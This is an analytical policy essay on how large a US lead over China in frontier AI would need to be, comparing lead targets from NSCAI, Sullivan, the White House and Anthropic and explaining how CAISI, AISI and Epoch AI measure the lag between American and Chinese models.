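# How large a lead in frontier AI is needed over adversaries, and what would justify the number

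## What a required lead is and what would justify one

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI. Many American officials and companies hold that the United States and its allies must stay ahead, and some say by how much. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that develops the Claude models, gives 12 to 24 months. Engineers set the height of a flood wall by estimating the flood, and a required lead in AI would need a comparable calculation. That calculation would have to specify who the rival is, what the leader needs the time to do, and what the rival must not be able to do before the leader finishes.

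### Frontier models, leads, adversaries and threat assessments

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models in existence at a given date. The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) used a similar relative definition, covering general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a broader definition in *Our mission*, which includes any general-purpose model that outperforms all those that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Legislators tend to prefer a measurable threshold. California's SB 53 covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). But computing is a rough guide to danger,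 because a small model may have harmful abilities and a large one only benign ones, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out. Leads should therefore be judged by what the models can do.

A lead is the time between one side reaching a level of AI capability and the other side reaching it. For the side behind, the same interval is a lag. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a leading and a following country, distinguishes several things a "lead" can mean. The capability gap is how much better the leader's models are. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop advancing and still remain ahead. In the paper's illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that halts, because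 most of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there are fewer left to learn as the gap closes. A six-month lag today is therefore not enough to predict when the follower will match the leader's newest model, because that also depends on what the leader does next.

An adversary is any state or group that might use the capability against the leader or its allies. In most of the debate, the term refers to the government of China. Anthropic names the Chinese Communist Party, partly because China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories trying to build frontier AI. Criminal and terrorist groups are adversaries too, but they generally depend on models built by others.

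A threat assessment is an official or expert judgement of what an adversary can do, what it intends, and what it may be able to do by a given date. Setting a lead target requires those dates, but many assessments are much stronger on intentions than on dates.

### The lead that exists, the lead that policy could achieve and the lead that is required

People argue about all three of these in months, and so they slide easily from one to another.

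The existing lead can be observed, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. But an observed lead can be less secure than it looks. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another state can close most of it overnight by stealing a model's parameters or copying research secrets. Parrack would rather rely on the American advantage in computing power, which is roughly nine to one. That advantage is real, but it does not convert into months at any fixed rate.

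The achievable lead is a forecast of what policy could produce. Anthropic, for example, writes that it "may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States tightens its controls on chips and curbs distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the same type of estimate, putting Chinese laboratories 13 to 14 months back if they could not follow closely behind American ones. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue for estimating how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. That suits their purpose better than measuring the present lag, but it is still a question about what would happen, not about how much lead anyone needs.

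The required lead is the shortest lead that lets the leader finish a stated task before the adversary reaches a stated capability. It comes from the task, not from benchmarks or a forecast of what export controls would do. A country that needs three months for some purpose and already has seven can stop worrying about that purpose. If it needs thirty months and the best available policy yields fourteen, it has to find some other protection. People who know only the achievable lead cannot tell which situation they are in.

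### When a lead is long enough

Write L for the lead and R for the response time, meaning the time the leader needs to finish the task for which it wants the lead. Count both from the day the leader first has access to the capability. The lead is sufficient for that task when

L ≥ R

and L − R is the margin.

Suppose that on 1 January an American company has a model that can find flaws in hospital software and chain them into a working attack. The full response takes nine months, ending on 1 October when the last hospital installs the last fix. An adversary has an equally capable model on 1 August, seven months after the American company. R is therefore 9 and L is 7, and the adversary has its model two months before the response is complete. Hospitals that finished by the end of July are safe from these particular flaws, but the others remain exposed through August and September. Either two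 more months of lead or a response that took seven months would have closed the gap, and the inequality gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Those nine months need not be nine months of repairs. Suppose the repairs take six. The government needs two months to grasp what the model can do, and one more goes on deciding who pays and who begins. In general,

R = time to notice + time to start + time to do the work

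and in this case the delays alone cause the failure. Without them R would be six, and the same seven-month lead would suffice with a month to spare. Slow starts are common on the defending side: *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of AI in cyber defence, finds that defenders often adopt such tools later than attackers do. A forecast works the other way. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues (Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*) that tests of whether current models help novices make biological weapons can warn defenders early enough to begin before the capability spreads. Work that starts before the model exists comes straight off R.

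Gan uses a condition of the same form for a different problem, an agreed pause in AI development that the follower secretly breaks. The time the leader takes to detect the breach, plus the time it takes to restart its own programme, must be shorter than the follower's catch-up time. Because the follower's computing power keeps growing during the pause, catch-up time falls in Gan's calibration from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year. Detection that takes ten months is therefore soon enough at first but too late a year later. The inputs are assumptions, but here too a response time that was once short enough needs to be checked again whenever L changes.

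"First access" also has no single date, because different defenders get access on different days. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave selected firms early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find software flaws. The partners' disclosures of flaws nearly doubled in March 2026, when they were using the model privately, a month before Anthropic announced the project. Roughly 150 more organisations got access in June. If, for illustration, an adversary matched the model seven months after March, the early partners would have seven months to prepare and the June entrants four. The problem is worse for allied countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that defensive benefits go to those who can obtain, afford and run the best systems, and that another state's export decision can cut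 a country off from those systems.

A similar issue arises with models that a company keeps to itself. ChinaTalk estimates that public release dates understate the American lead by about two months, since Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their strongest models internally before release. In the hospital case, two extra months would raise L from seven to nine and just meet the requirement, but only if the firms repairing hospital software could use the model as soon as the developer has it. If only the developer's own staff can use it, the repairs also start two months later, so R becomes eleven and the adversary is still two months early.

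The end of the response is also easy to misplace. Mosk found that firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese technology firms without it, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. But the data cover fixes by the software's makers, not whether or when users installed them. For a hospital, R runs until the hospital installs the fix. The deadline can even fall before the adversary has the capability. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that everyone must replace encryption vulnerable to future quantum computers before those machines exist, and earlier still where secrets have to last, because an eavesdropper can store messages now and read them later.

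Some responses take longer than any lead under discussion. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the Columbia-class missile submarine, whose construction formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI exposed a weakness that only a new class of vessel could fix, R would be about a decade, and it would hardly matter whether the lead was 12 or 24 months.

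### What a justified target has to state

Anyone who proposes a required lead should be able to fill in five entries. The hospital case serves again as the illustration.

1. The harmful event. Attackers shut down hospitals in several states at once. "China gets ahead" is too vague to plan against.
2. The capability threshold that enables it, meaning the level of AI performance at which the threat becomes real. Here it is a model that can find and chain the flaws without an expert's help.
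3. When the adversary is likely to cross that threshold. This should be a range of dates with some statement of confidence, and it comes from a threat assessment.
4. What the leader will do in the interval. Software makers search their code with the new model and write fixes, and hospitals install them.
5. How long that takes, including the time to notice and to start.

The required lead is the time the leader needs to complete a specific action before the adversary catches up. The date when the adversary is expected to catch up shows whether the leader already has that much time. Nobody can check either figure unless the event and threshold that count as catching up are specified, because nobody would know which model to watch for.

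Part of this scheme is familiar from AI safety policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if they are missing. Such a promise has a threshold and an action, but it doesn't need a forecast because the developer controls its own release date. The leader cannot simply postpone an adversary's model, so a lead target also needs the two entries about time.

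Analysts must also decide which event the adversary's date refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the demonstration of a capability from its operational use and from its wider effects on society, which may come years apart, and recommends that security policy follow the demonstration. Using the demonstration date is the cautious choice for protecting hospitals. It also gives a shorter L than counting to the first real attack, so two analysts can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the lead is long enough.

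The more usual argument doesn't establish how large a lead is required. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts". That is a reason to want a longer lead, but it applies equally at seven, seventeen or seventy months, so no lead could ever satisfy it. Months also don't all count equally. In the hospital case, an eighth month protects some more hospitals but leaves the task unfinished, the ninth completes it, and a tenth adds a safety margin.

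In fairness to Sacks, insurance is worth having, because L and R are both estimates and a longer lead makes it more likely that the true L exceeds the true R. How much insurance to take depends on how uncertain the estimates are and on what must be given up to gain the extra months. AI safety is one thing that might be given up. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, warned at a Harvard forum against trading it away for the sake of the lead, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

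### States with their own models and groups that download them

A state with capable laboratories crosses a capability threshold when one of them trains a model that meets it, perhaps months before outsiders know. A criminal or terrorist group usually crosses it when someone publishes such a model with open weights, meaning anyone can download and run it. Once it is published, the developer cannot withdraw it. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes the interval before open models catch up as preparation time for defenders, and puts it at four to seven months for cyber skills.

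For now, these two dates are close together because Chinese companies have published many of their best models. Anthropic reports that they now seem to be keeping the best ones private, and if that continues, the dates will move apart. Suppose that in the hospital case the Chinese government has an equal model after seven months and an open-weight version appears after eleven. The nine-month response would then be two months too late against the state, but would be finished two months before the groups could get the model.

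The task that a lead must allow time for may differ, as well as the date. Toner separates policies that aim at the frontier, which keeps moving, from policies that aim at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Once somebody has a fixed capability, it rapidly gets cheaper to reproduce, so Toner doubts that anyone can keep it from small groups for long. The delay still provides what Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Once that work is complete, the leader needs no further lead over that capability. But a rival state keeps building stronger models, so the leader must meet the condition L ≥ R against it again at each new threshold.

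The time an adversary spends preparing after it gets the model also varies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts attackers partly by how long they pursue an objective, since patient ones can scout a target, recover from failed attempts and wait for a good moment. As a proxy, it uses the time intruders spent inside computer networks, which was a week or less in about 42 percent of cases and more than six months in about 12 percent. This wide spread gives a planner little basis for adding a few months of enemy preparation to L.

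## The lead targets that have been stated and the reasons given for them

American officials set lead targets for chips before anyone set them for AI models. They measured the lead in generations of manufacturing technology, each of which fits smaller transistors onto a chip. Later official goals have been vaguer, and the range now cited, in months, comes from a company.

### Two generations ahead in chips

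Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on AI and defence. In its final report, published in March 2021, the Commission called for the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead" of potential adversaries in microelectronics and to revive chip manufacturing at home. The Commission's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) applied the goal to China by name. It proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse by default to sell China their best lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. It also proposed a tax credit to attract chip plants to America.

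The Commission's target of two generations in chips works out to a lead of roughly five years, based on two estimates in a think tank report. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) put SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, about five years behind Taiwan's TSMC. It also quoted the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson, who put Chinese firms two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. Together, the estimates imply about two and a half years per generation. Chinese AI models, by contrast, have trailed American ones by about seven months on Epoch AI's measure, so a target for chips is evidently a poor guide to the lead in AI that would come with it.

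The target of two generations seems to have come from the lead the United States had at the time. Robert Work, who helped lead the Commission, said at the report's launch that the country was already two generations ahead in advanced hardware, in remarks that the consultancy WestExec republished. The existing lead is not evidence that two generations are enough or that one would be too few, though keeping it is a natural goal. Work also warned that China might absorb Taiwan, where much of the world's hardware comes from, and turn the American lead into a deficit. A longer lead over factories in mainland China would be little protection against that, because the American lead depends on the factories in Taiwan.

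The Commission did fairly well on the five entries that a justified target needs. Its task, rebuilding American chip manufacturing, has an end. It also proposed that officials designing an export control estimate how long a rival would need to build its own substitute, which would give a date for the adversary. To derive a required lead, the Commission would also have had to pick a harmful event, find the level of chip performance that makes the event possible, and estimate how long the rebuilding would take. Suppose China would match today's best chips in five years. The lead would be a year too short if the new American plants needed six years, and long enough if they needed four.

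### As large a lead as possible

Eighteen months later, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, abandoned a fixed target. Sullivan said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" on which staying a couple of generations ahead was enough. On such a scale, the export limit can rise with the frontier, so China's chips keep improving while the gap stays the same. For example, if American firms make generation ten, China may buy generation eight, and when they reach generation twelve, it may buy generation ten. Sullivan wanted instead to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced logic and memory chips.

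In the speech, Sullivan gives one reason for the change, which is that these technologies are "foundational". This is a reasonable argument, because advanced chips have so many uses, from weapons design to drug discovery, that nobody could list every harmful one and work out a response time for each. Maximising the lead therefore looks like the safe choice. But how large a lead is "possible" depends on what a country will give up to get it, and Sullivan didn't set a limit on that. Officials therefore can't tell from the goal when another restriction would no longer be worth the sacrifice.

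Sullivan may also have had a second purpose. In the same passage, he praises the export controls on Russia, which had forced its army to take chips out of dishwashers, and concludes that controls can wear down an adversary's forces over time. If the aim is to weaken the adversary, the leader isn't waiting to finish anything, so L ≥ R does not apply. The justification would have to come from how much the controls harm the adversary and what drawbacks they have.

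After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its technological rivalry with China, something the 2022 formula did not provide.

### Dominance as a goal

President Trump's foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", without specifying how many months or years ahead the United States must be. A rival one month behind would presumably count as a challenge, but so might a rival three years behind with far more factories. The plan's website is somewhat more concrete. It calls for stricter enforcement of the controls on AI chips, closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and turning the American advantage into a lasting alliance.

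The plan comes close to giving a timetable when it argues that the risks in American frontier models probably preview what foreign adversaries will have "in the near future" (quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*). The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A government that tests its own country's best model learns what the adversary will be able to do after a delay equal to the lead. If the plan had given a range of months instead of "near future", it would have had a date for the adversary, and the tests could have supplied the capability threshold.

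Congress has mostly focused on inputs. According to Anthropic, the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to stop Chinese firms from using restricted American chips in foreign data centres, but the Senate had not passed the bill by mid-May. A House committee also unanimously approved a bill against distillation. In July, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Congress was preparing further limits on chips and chipmaking equipment. Neither account gives the length of lead the bills should produce. Legislators can agree to block a shipment without agreeing on how far ahead the United States has to be, which may be one reason these bills have drawn such wide support.

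### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May 2026, while Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip exports. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* says the timing was no coincidence. The paper describes two versions of the year 2028, one in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, and another in which Chinese models are only a few months behind.

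The length of the lead depends on policy. To secure the longer lead, Anthropic wants the government to spend more on catching chip smugglers, end Chinese access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, and close the gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment and its maintenance. It wants Congress to make clear that unauthorised distillation is illegal, and American laboratories to share what they know about such attempts with each other and the government. It also asks the government to promote American AI abroad, mainly so that other countries depend on American systems rather than Chinese ones.

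The figure is an estimate of what these policies could achieve, and Anthropic does not show how it arrived at it. Two months later, Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum that the American lead averaged six to nine months and could have been "a year to 18 months" if Chinese firms had not distilled American models, as Seth reported. This may help explain the figure, since ending distillation would then be enough to reach the lower part of Anthropic's range, and tighter chip controls might account for the rest. That explanation is a guess, because Chhabra did not present his remarks as a derivation of the figure.

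Other passages argue that a long lead would be useful. Anthropic gives the example of an American model in 2028 that is as large an advance as Claude Mythos Preview was in April 2026, with China having nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. These dates add no evidence, since they are just 2028 plus 12 or 24 months. Anthropic does say that the interval would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules and norms of frontier AI. The paper claims several other benefits, and each would need its own calculation.

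| Benefit that Anthropic claims | What the leader would do with the time | What would determine how long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies set the rules for frontier AI | Agree on rules and bring them into force | The pace of legislatures and of talks between allies |
| American and allied networks become harder to penetrate | Find flaws, fix them and install the fixes | The slowest operators of important systems |
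| Laboratories feel less pressure to neglect safety | Test models and correct faults before release | The length of the tests and corrections |
| Beijing has more reason to cooperate on AI governance and trade | Negotiate | How soon both governments are ready to sign |
| The American advantage deters aggression | Nothing that ends | The advantage must last as long as the danger |

The same 12 to 24 months is unlikely to suit all of these goals. An agreement among dozens of governments could easily take longer, and deterrence has no completion date. Anthropic has some data suggesting that part of the cybersecurity work can go quickly. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost twenty times as many security flaws in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. At the old pace, that many fixes would have taken well over a year and a half. The data cover only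 one month's work by one capable team, and they leave out organisations that are slow to install fixes. Still, they are evidence about response time, which Anthropic uses only to argue that policymakers should hurry.

The paper's arguments for a 12-month lead would also apply to a lead of 6 or 36 months. With a six-month lead, a Chinese laboratory would match a January 2028 model in July 2028, and with a 36-month lead it would do so in January 2031. In both cases, democracies would get some breathing room, networks would become somewhat safer and laboratories would feel somewhat less pressure. These arguments favour a longer lead over a shorter one, but none of them shows why 12 months would be enough and 11 too few. Anthropic also writes that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview before an American one did, the Communist Party would have had first access to a tool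 for breaking into American infrastructure. This argument supports only being first, which a one-month lead would achieve.

The paper describes harmful events, such as Chinese military hackers gaining the ability to disrupt essential services. One of its thresholds, Mythos Preview's ability to find and chain software flaws, can be tested, but no test exists for Anthropic's main threshold, "a country of geniuses in a data center", its phrase for transformative AI. The adversary's date depends on the success of Anthropic's own policies, not on a threat assessment. The paper gives no estimate of how long any of the tasks would take.

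Anthropic also probably meant 12 to 24 months as the lead it hopes the United States will have in 2028, not as a point at which the country could stop. The company rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects a continuing contest, and in its favourable scenario the lead is still widening that year.

### The case for a rough number

Someone could concede all of this and still defend the target. Nobody knows how fast AI will advance, what it will make possible first or how well governments will react. If officials wait for a respectable estimate of the response time, they may lose the chance to lengthen the lead, which Anthropic thinks will not last. A rough goal can still settle some decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that the response will take 10, 20 or 30 months and that the three are equally likely. A seven-month lead is too short in every case, a 12-month lead is long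 enough in one of the three, and a 24-month lead is long enough in two. The government can see that it should start lengthening the lead without knowing which case is correct.

A number also helps people work together. NSCAI complained that the United States had no stated principles for protecting technology, and argued that having some would make agencies' decisions more consistent and help companies know what to expect. A published target could do the same for a laboratory, a customs office and an allied government that each control part of the problem. People can also see when a number has been missed. If Chinese models are eight months behind at the end of 2028, Anthropic's policies either did not work or were not tried, whereas nobody could prove that a lead was smaller than "possible".

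This is a good argument for inexpensive steps, such as enforcing existing export controls. It gets weaker as the steps become more expensive, because the government has to know whether the eighteenth month of lead is worth as much as the eighth. It also depends on the assumed range of 10 to 30 months. If the real tasks take three to six months, the lead Chhabra describes is already long enough. If they take five years, doubling or tripling that lead still leaves most of the work undone. So even a rough target needs a rough estimate of the response time, and Anthropic could have offered one with wide margins.

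### Jeffrey Ding's objections

The most detailed criticism comes from *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread. Ding questions whether the next two years are decisive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out two scenarios in a January 2025 essay and expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. The expected year is now 2028. Ding has been hearing since 2017 that general AI is two years away.

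The accusation of a slipping deadline is a little unfair, because Anthropic writes that it expects transformative systems to have arrived by 2028, which could still mean 2027. But Ding's underlying point doesn't depend on the accusation. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the side effects of export controls have time to build up. China may develop its own advanced chip industry, and manufacturers may rearrange their supply chains so that future controls cannot reach them. By extending its lead in 2028, when it mattered little, the United States would then have put at risk its much more important lead in 2036. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls and that they show little sign of catching up.

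Ding expects a long delay because the more than ten general-purpose technologies Ding studied spread slowly through economies, and armed forces took decades to absorb electricity. Unlike electricity, AI can help improve itself. Anthropic expects AI to speed up its own development more and more, and Ding accepts that this could make AI an exception. But Ding points to a team of three engineers at OpenAI who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. Such changes would be much harder across a whole economy or army.

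A reader who admires Ding's book commented that the essay doesn't take seriously the possibility of massive improvement on a short timeline. The criticism is fair, because the working week of three engineers is weak evidence about how fast models will improve, though it is better evidence about how fast organisations adapt. If models improve very quickly while hospitals and ministries change at their usual speed, threats will arrive early and responses will take as long as ever, so even 24 months might be too short. If adversaries are also slow to use new models, the leader gets extra time. The disagreement over speed could therefore make the required lead much longer or much shorter, and neither Ding nor Anthropic has tried to work out by how much.

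Ding also calls the choice between two scenarios a false dichotomy. The present situation fits neither well, because Chhabra's estimate of six to nine months falls between "a few months" and 12. Anthropic's unfavourable scenario also combines near-equal models with fast adoption, but the two don't have to go together. According to Ding, Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, so China might have models almost as good as America's and still get less out of them. Ding doubts that a China close to the frontier would entrench repression around the world, and compares this fear with the earlier hope that the internet would spread democracy. Ding also thinks a larger American lead may not help with safety, because the chip controls that produce it would make Beijing less willing to cooperate.

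For choosing a target, the lack of information about intermediate leads is the more serious of the two problems. The required lead is somewhere between a few months and two years, or beyond that range. Finding it requires working out what the United States could complete with a lead of 9, 12 or 15 months, which can't be determined from a very good outcome at one end of the range and a very bad one at the other, even if both are described accurately.

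### Commercial interests

Ding remarks that many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic's paper now work for the company or hope to, including former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy. Chhabra moved from the administration to Anthropic. Brookings' *Global China* (2022), the transcript of an event held two weeks after Sullivan's speech, lists Chhabra as the National Security Council's senior director for technology. This may show only that Chhabra has held the same opinion in both jobs. But Anthropic would gain financially from rules that stop Chinese rivals from copying its models and restrict the chips they train on, and from a government campaign to sell American AI abroad. Other American companies profit from Chinese models. The AI search company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a model made by Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory.

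Chip companies also have interests on both sides. They gain from subsidies that politicians justify by the rivalry with China, and they lose sales when politicians restrict exports. NSCAI wanted narrow controls partly because sweeping ones could substantially damage the American chip industry, and it noted that China accounted for 29 percent of the world's imports of chipmaking equipment between 2014 and 2018. Technology companies also stood to gain from NSCAI's wider programme, which envisaged hundreds of billions of dollars of federal AI spending in the coming years, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

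Anthropic may be right despite its interest in the matter, and it may know things that others don't. Chhabra says that it closes millions of accounts linked to distillation each week, which few outsiders could measure. It would help if the company published how it gets from such data to its figure of 12 to 24 months, because readers who distrust its motives could then check the arithmetic.

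## How the present lead is measured

Anyone can test the models that American and Chinese companies have released, so outsiders can check a claim like Chhabra's that the lead is six to nine months. Testers give models from both countries the same tasks, estimate each model's ability, and find when the best American model was at the level of today's best Chinese model. In 2026 this method has given lags from about five weeks to ten months. Much of that spread comes from the testers' choice of tasks.

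### From test scores to months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the American government, gives the fullest account of the method. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

CAISI began with a large table of which models had solved which tasks. It covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. Simple averages from such a table would mislead, because some models skip some tests and because a hard task reveals more about a strong model than an easy one does. CAISI therefore adapted item response theory, which psychologists developed to grade exam candidates and exam questions at the same time. The chance p that a model solves a task is

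p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. The chance is 73 percent if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 88 percent if it is two units higher. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the successes and failures in the table.

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e to the power θ − δ. For two models attempting the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI scales ability so that every 200 points triples the odds. On that scale V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 roughly 12 times V4 Pro's odds on any given task, since 3 to the power 460/200 is about 12.5. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half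 the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 7 percent of the time, and on one that GPT-5.5 solves 90 percent of the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 42 percent of the time.

CAISI converts points to months by plotting each model's ability against its release date, a method detailed in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For each country, it keeps only the models that beat every earlier model from that country, and fits a straight line through those released since OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model trained to reason at length. The vertical distance between the American and Chinese lines is a difference in ability, and the horizontal distance is the lag. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI reported a lag of that length.

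The lag depends on how fast the leader improves as well as on the follower's ability. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in eight months, or about 57 a month. If it had risen twice as fast, V4 Pro would have trailed GPT-5.5 by the same number of points but by only four months.

A lag measured in months can shrink because the frontier is advancing faster, even if the follower is no closer in capability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the research firm Lyptus's finding that the length of hacking task AI can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were also 5.7 months behind, so they could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. At the average pace since 2019, the same twofold difference would have been a lag of 9.8 months. Britain's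 AISI found that open models' lag on cyber tasks fell from between 6 and 10 months in most of 2025 to between 4 and 7 months in 2026. Some of that fall may have come from faster progress at the frontier.

### Why the choice of tests matters more than the margin of error

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek and CAISI tested the same model, so the choice of tests changed the measured lag by six months. CAISI's 28-point margin of error matters far less, because at 57 points a month it equals about half a month.

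The individual scores show how both results are possible. V4 Pro was nearly level with GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, where it scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. It was also close on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks, with 74 percent against 81. But on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 44 percent against 78. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 it scored 46 against 79, and on a set of hacking challenges an estimated 32 against 71. DeepSeek's report did not include the last three tests.

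A single ability score hides this pattern because the formula assumes that GPT-5.5 has the same advantage in odds on every task, whether it is a geometry problem or a cyberattack. V4 Pro's performance in mathematics is therefore no reassurance about cyberattacks, and an eight-month lead may not hold where the concern is V4 Pro's use in mathematical research.

CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, which is a good defence against the suspicion that it picked them to flatter American models. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. Developers could not easily have trained on two of the tests. CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it private, and outsiders have had only limited access to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it used.

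Open models also lag further on private tests in a comparison of many more benchmarks. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing so. The lag was 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones. This is probably because developers of open models train on public test questions or close imitations of them, whether deliberately or by failing to filter their data. The analysis speculates that the lag on real work may be longer still. Some of the difference between public and private benchmarks could come from subject matter, because the two sets contain different tests. For instance, all three reasoning benchmarks are private.

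Even when the tests are fair, the measured lead depends on how they are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine it reported for V4 Pro, so it counted as much as the three mathematics contests together. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July, it left out abstract reasoning. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That suggests a lag of six months, compared with eight for V4 Pro. Yet GLM-5.2 scored much the same as V4 Pro on nearly every test they shared, with the clearest gain in hacking. Much of the apparent narrowing may therefore come from leaving out abstract reasoning.

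### Five lags for one model

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and CAISI, AISI and Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, all tested it. Artificial Analysis scored it on its Intelligence Index, which gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the index to find the earliest closed model that had scored at least as well as GLM-5.2.

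| Test | American model at a similar level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Z.ai itself placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the lag shorter than any in the table. But CAISI found that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

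AISI's two results differ because the tests measure different abilities. Each of the 70 short tasks isolates one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher, while the simulated attack requires a model to plan and carry out a long sequence of steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark takes this as a sign that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, but AISI's data fit his interpretation. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long task.

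### Epoch AI's running index

While CAISI and AISI test a few models closely, Epoch AI tracks many, using an index that combines their results on different benchmarks. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and counts how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that level. It treats scores within one point as equal. The gap averages seven months, the figure already quoted, and ranges from 4 to 14. The 14-month gap was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

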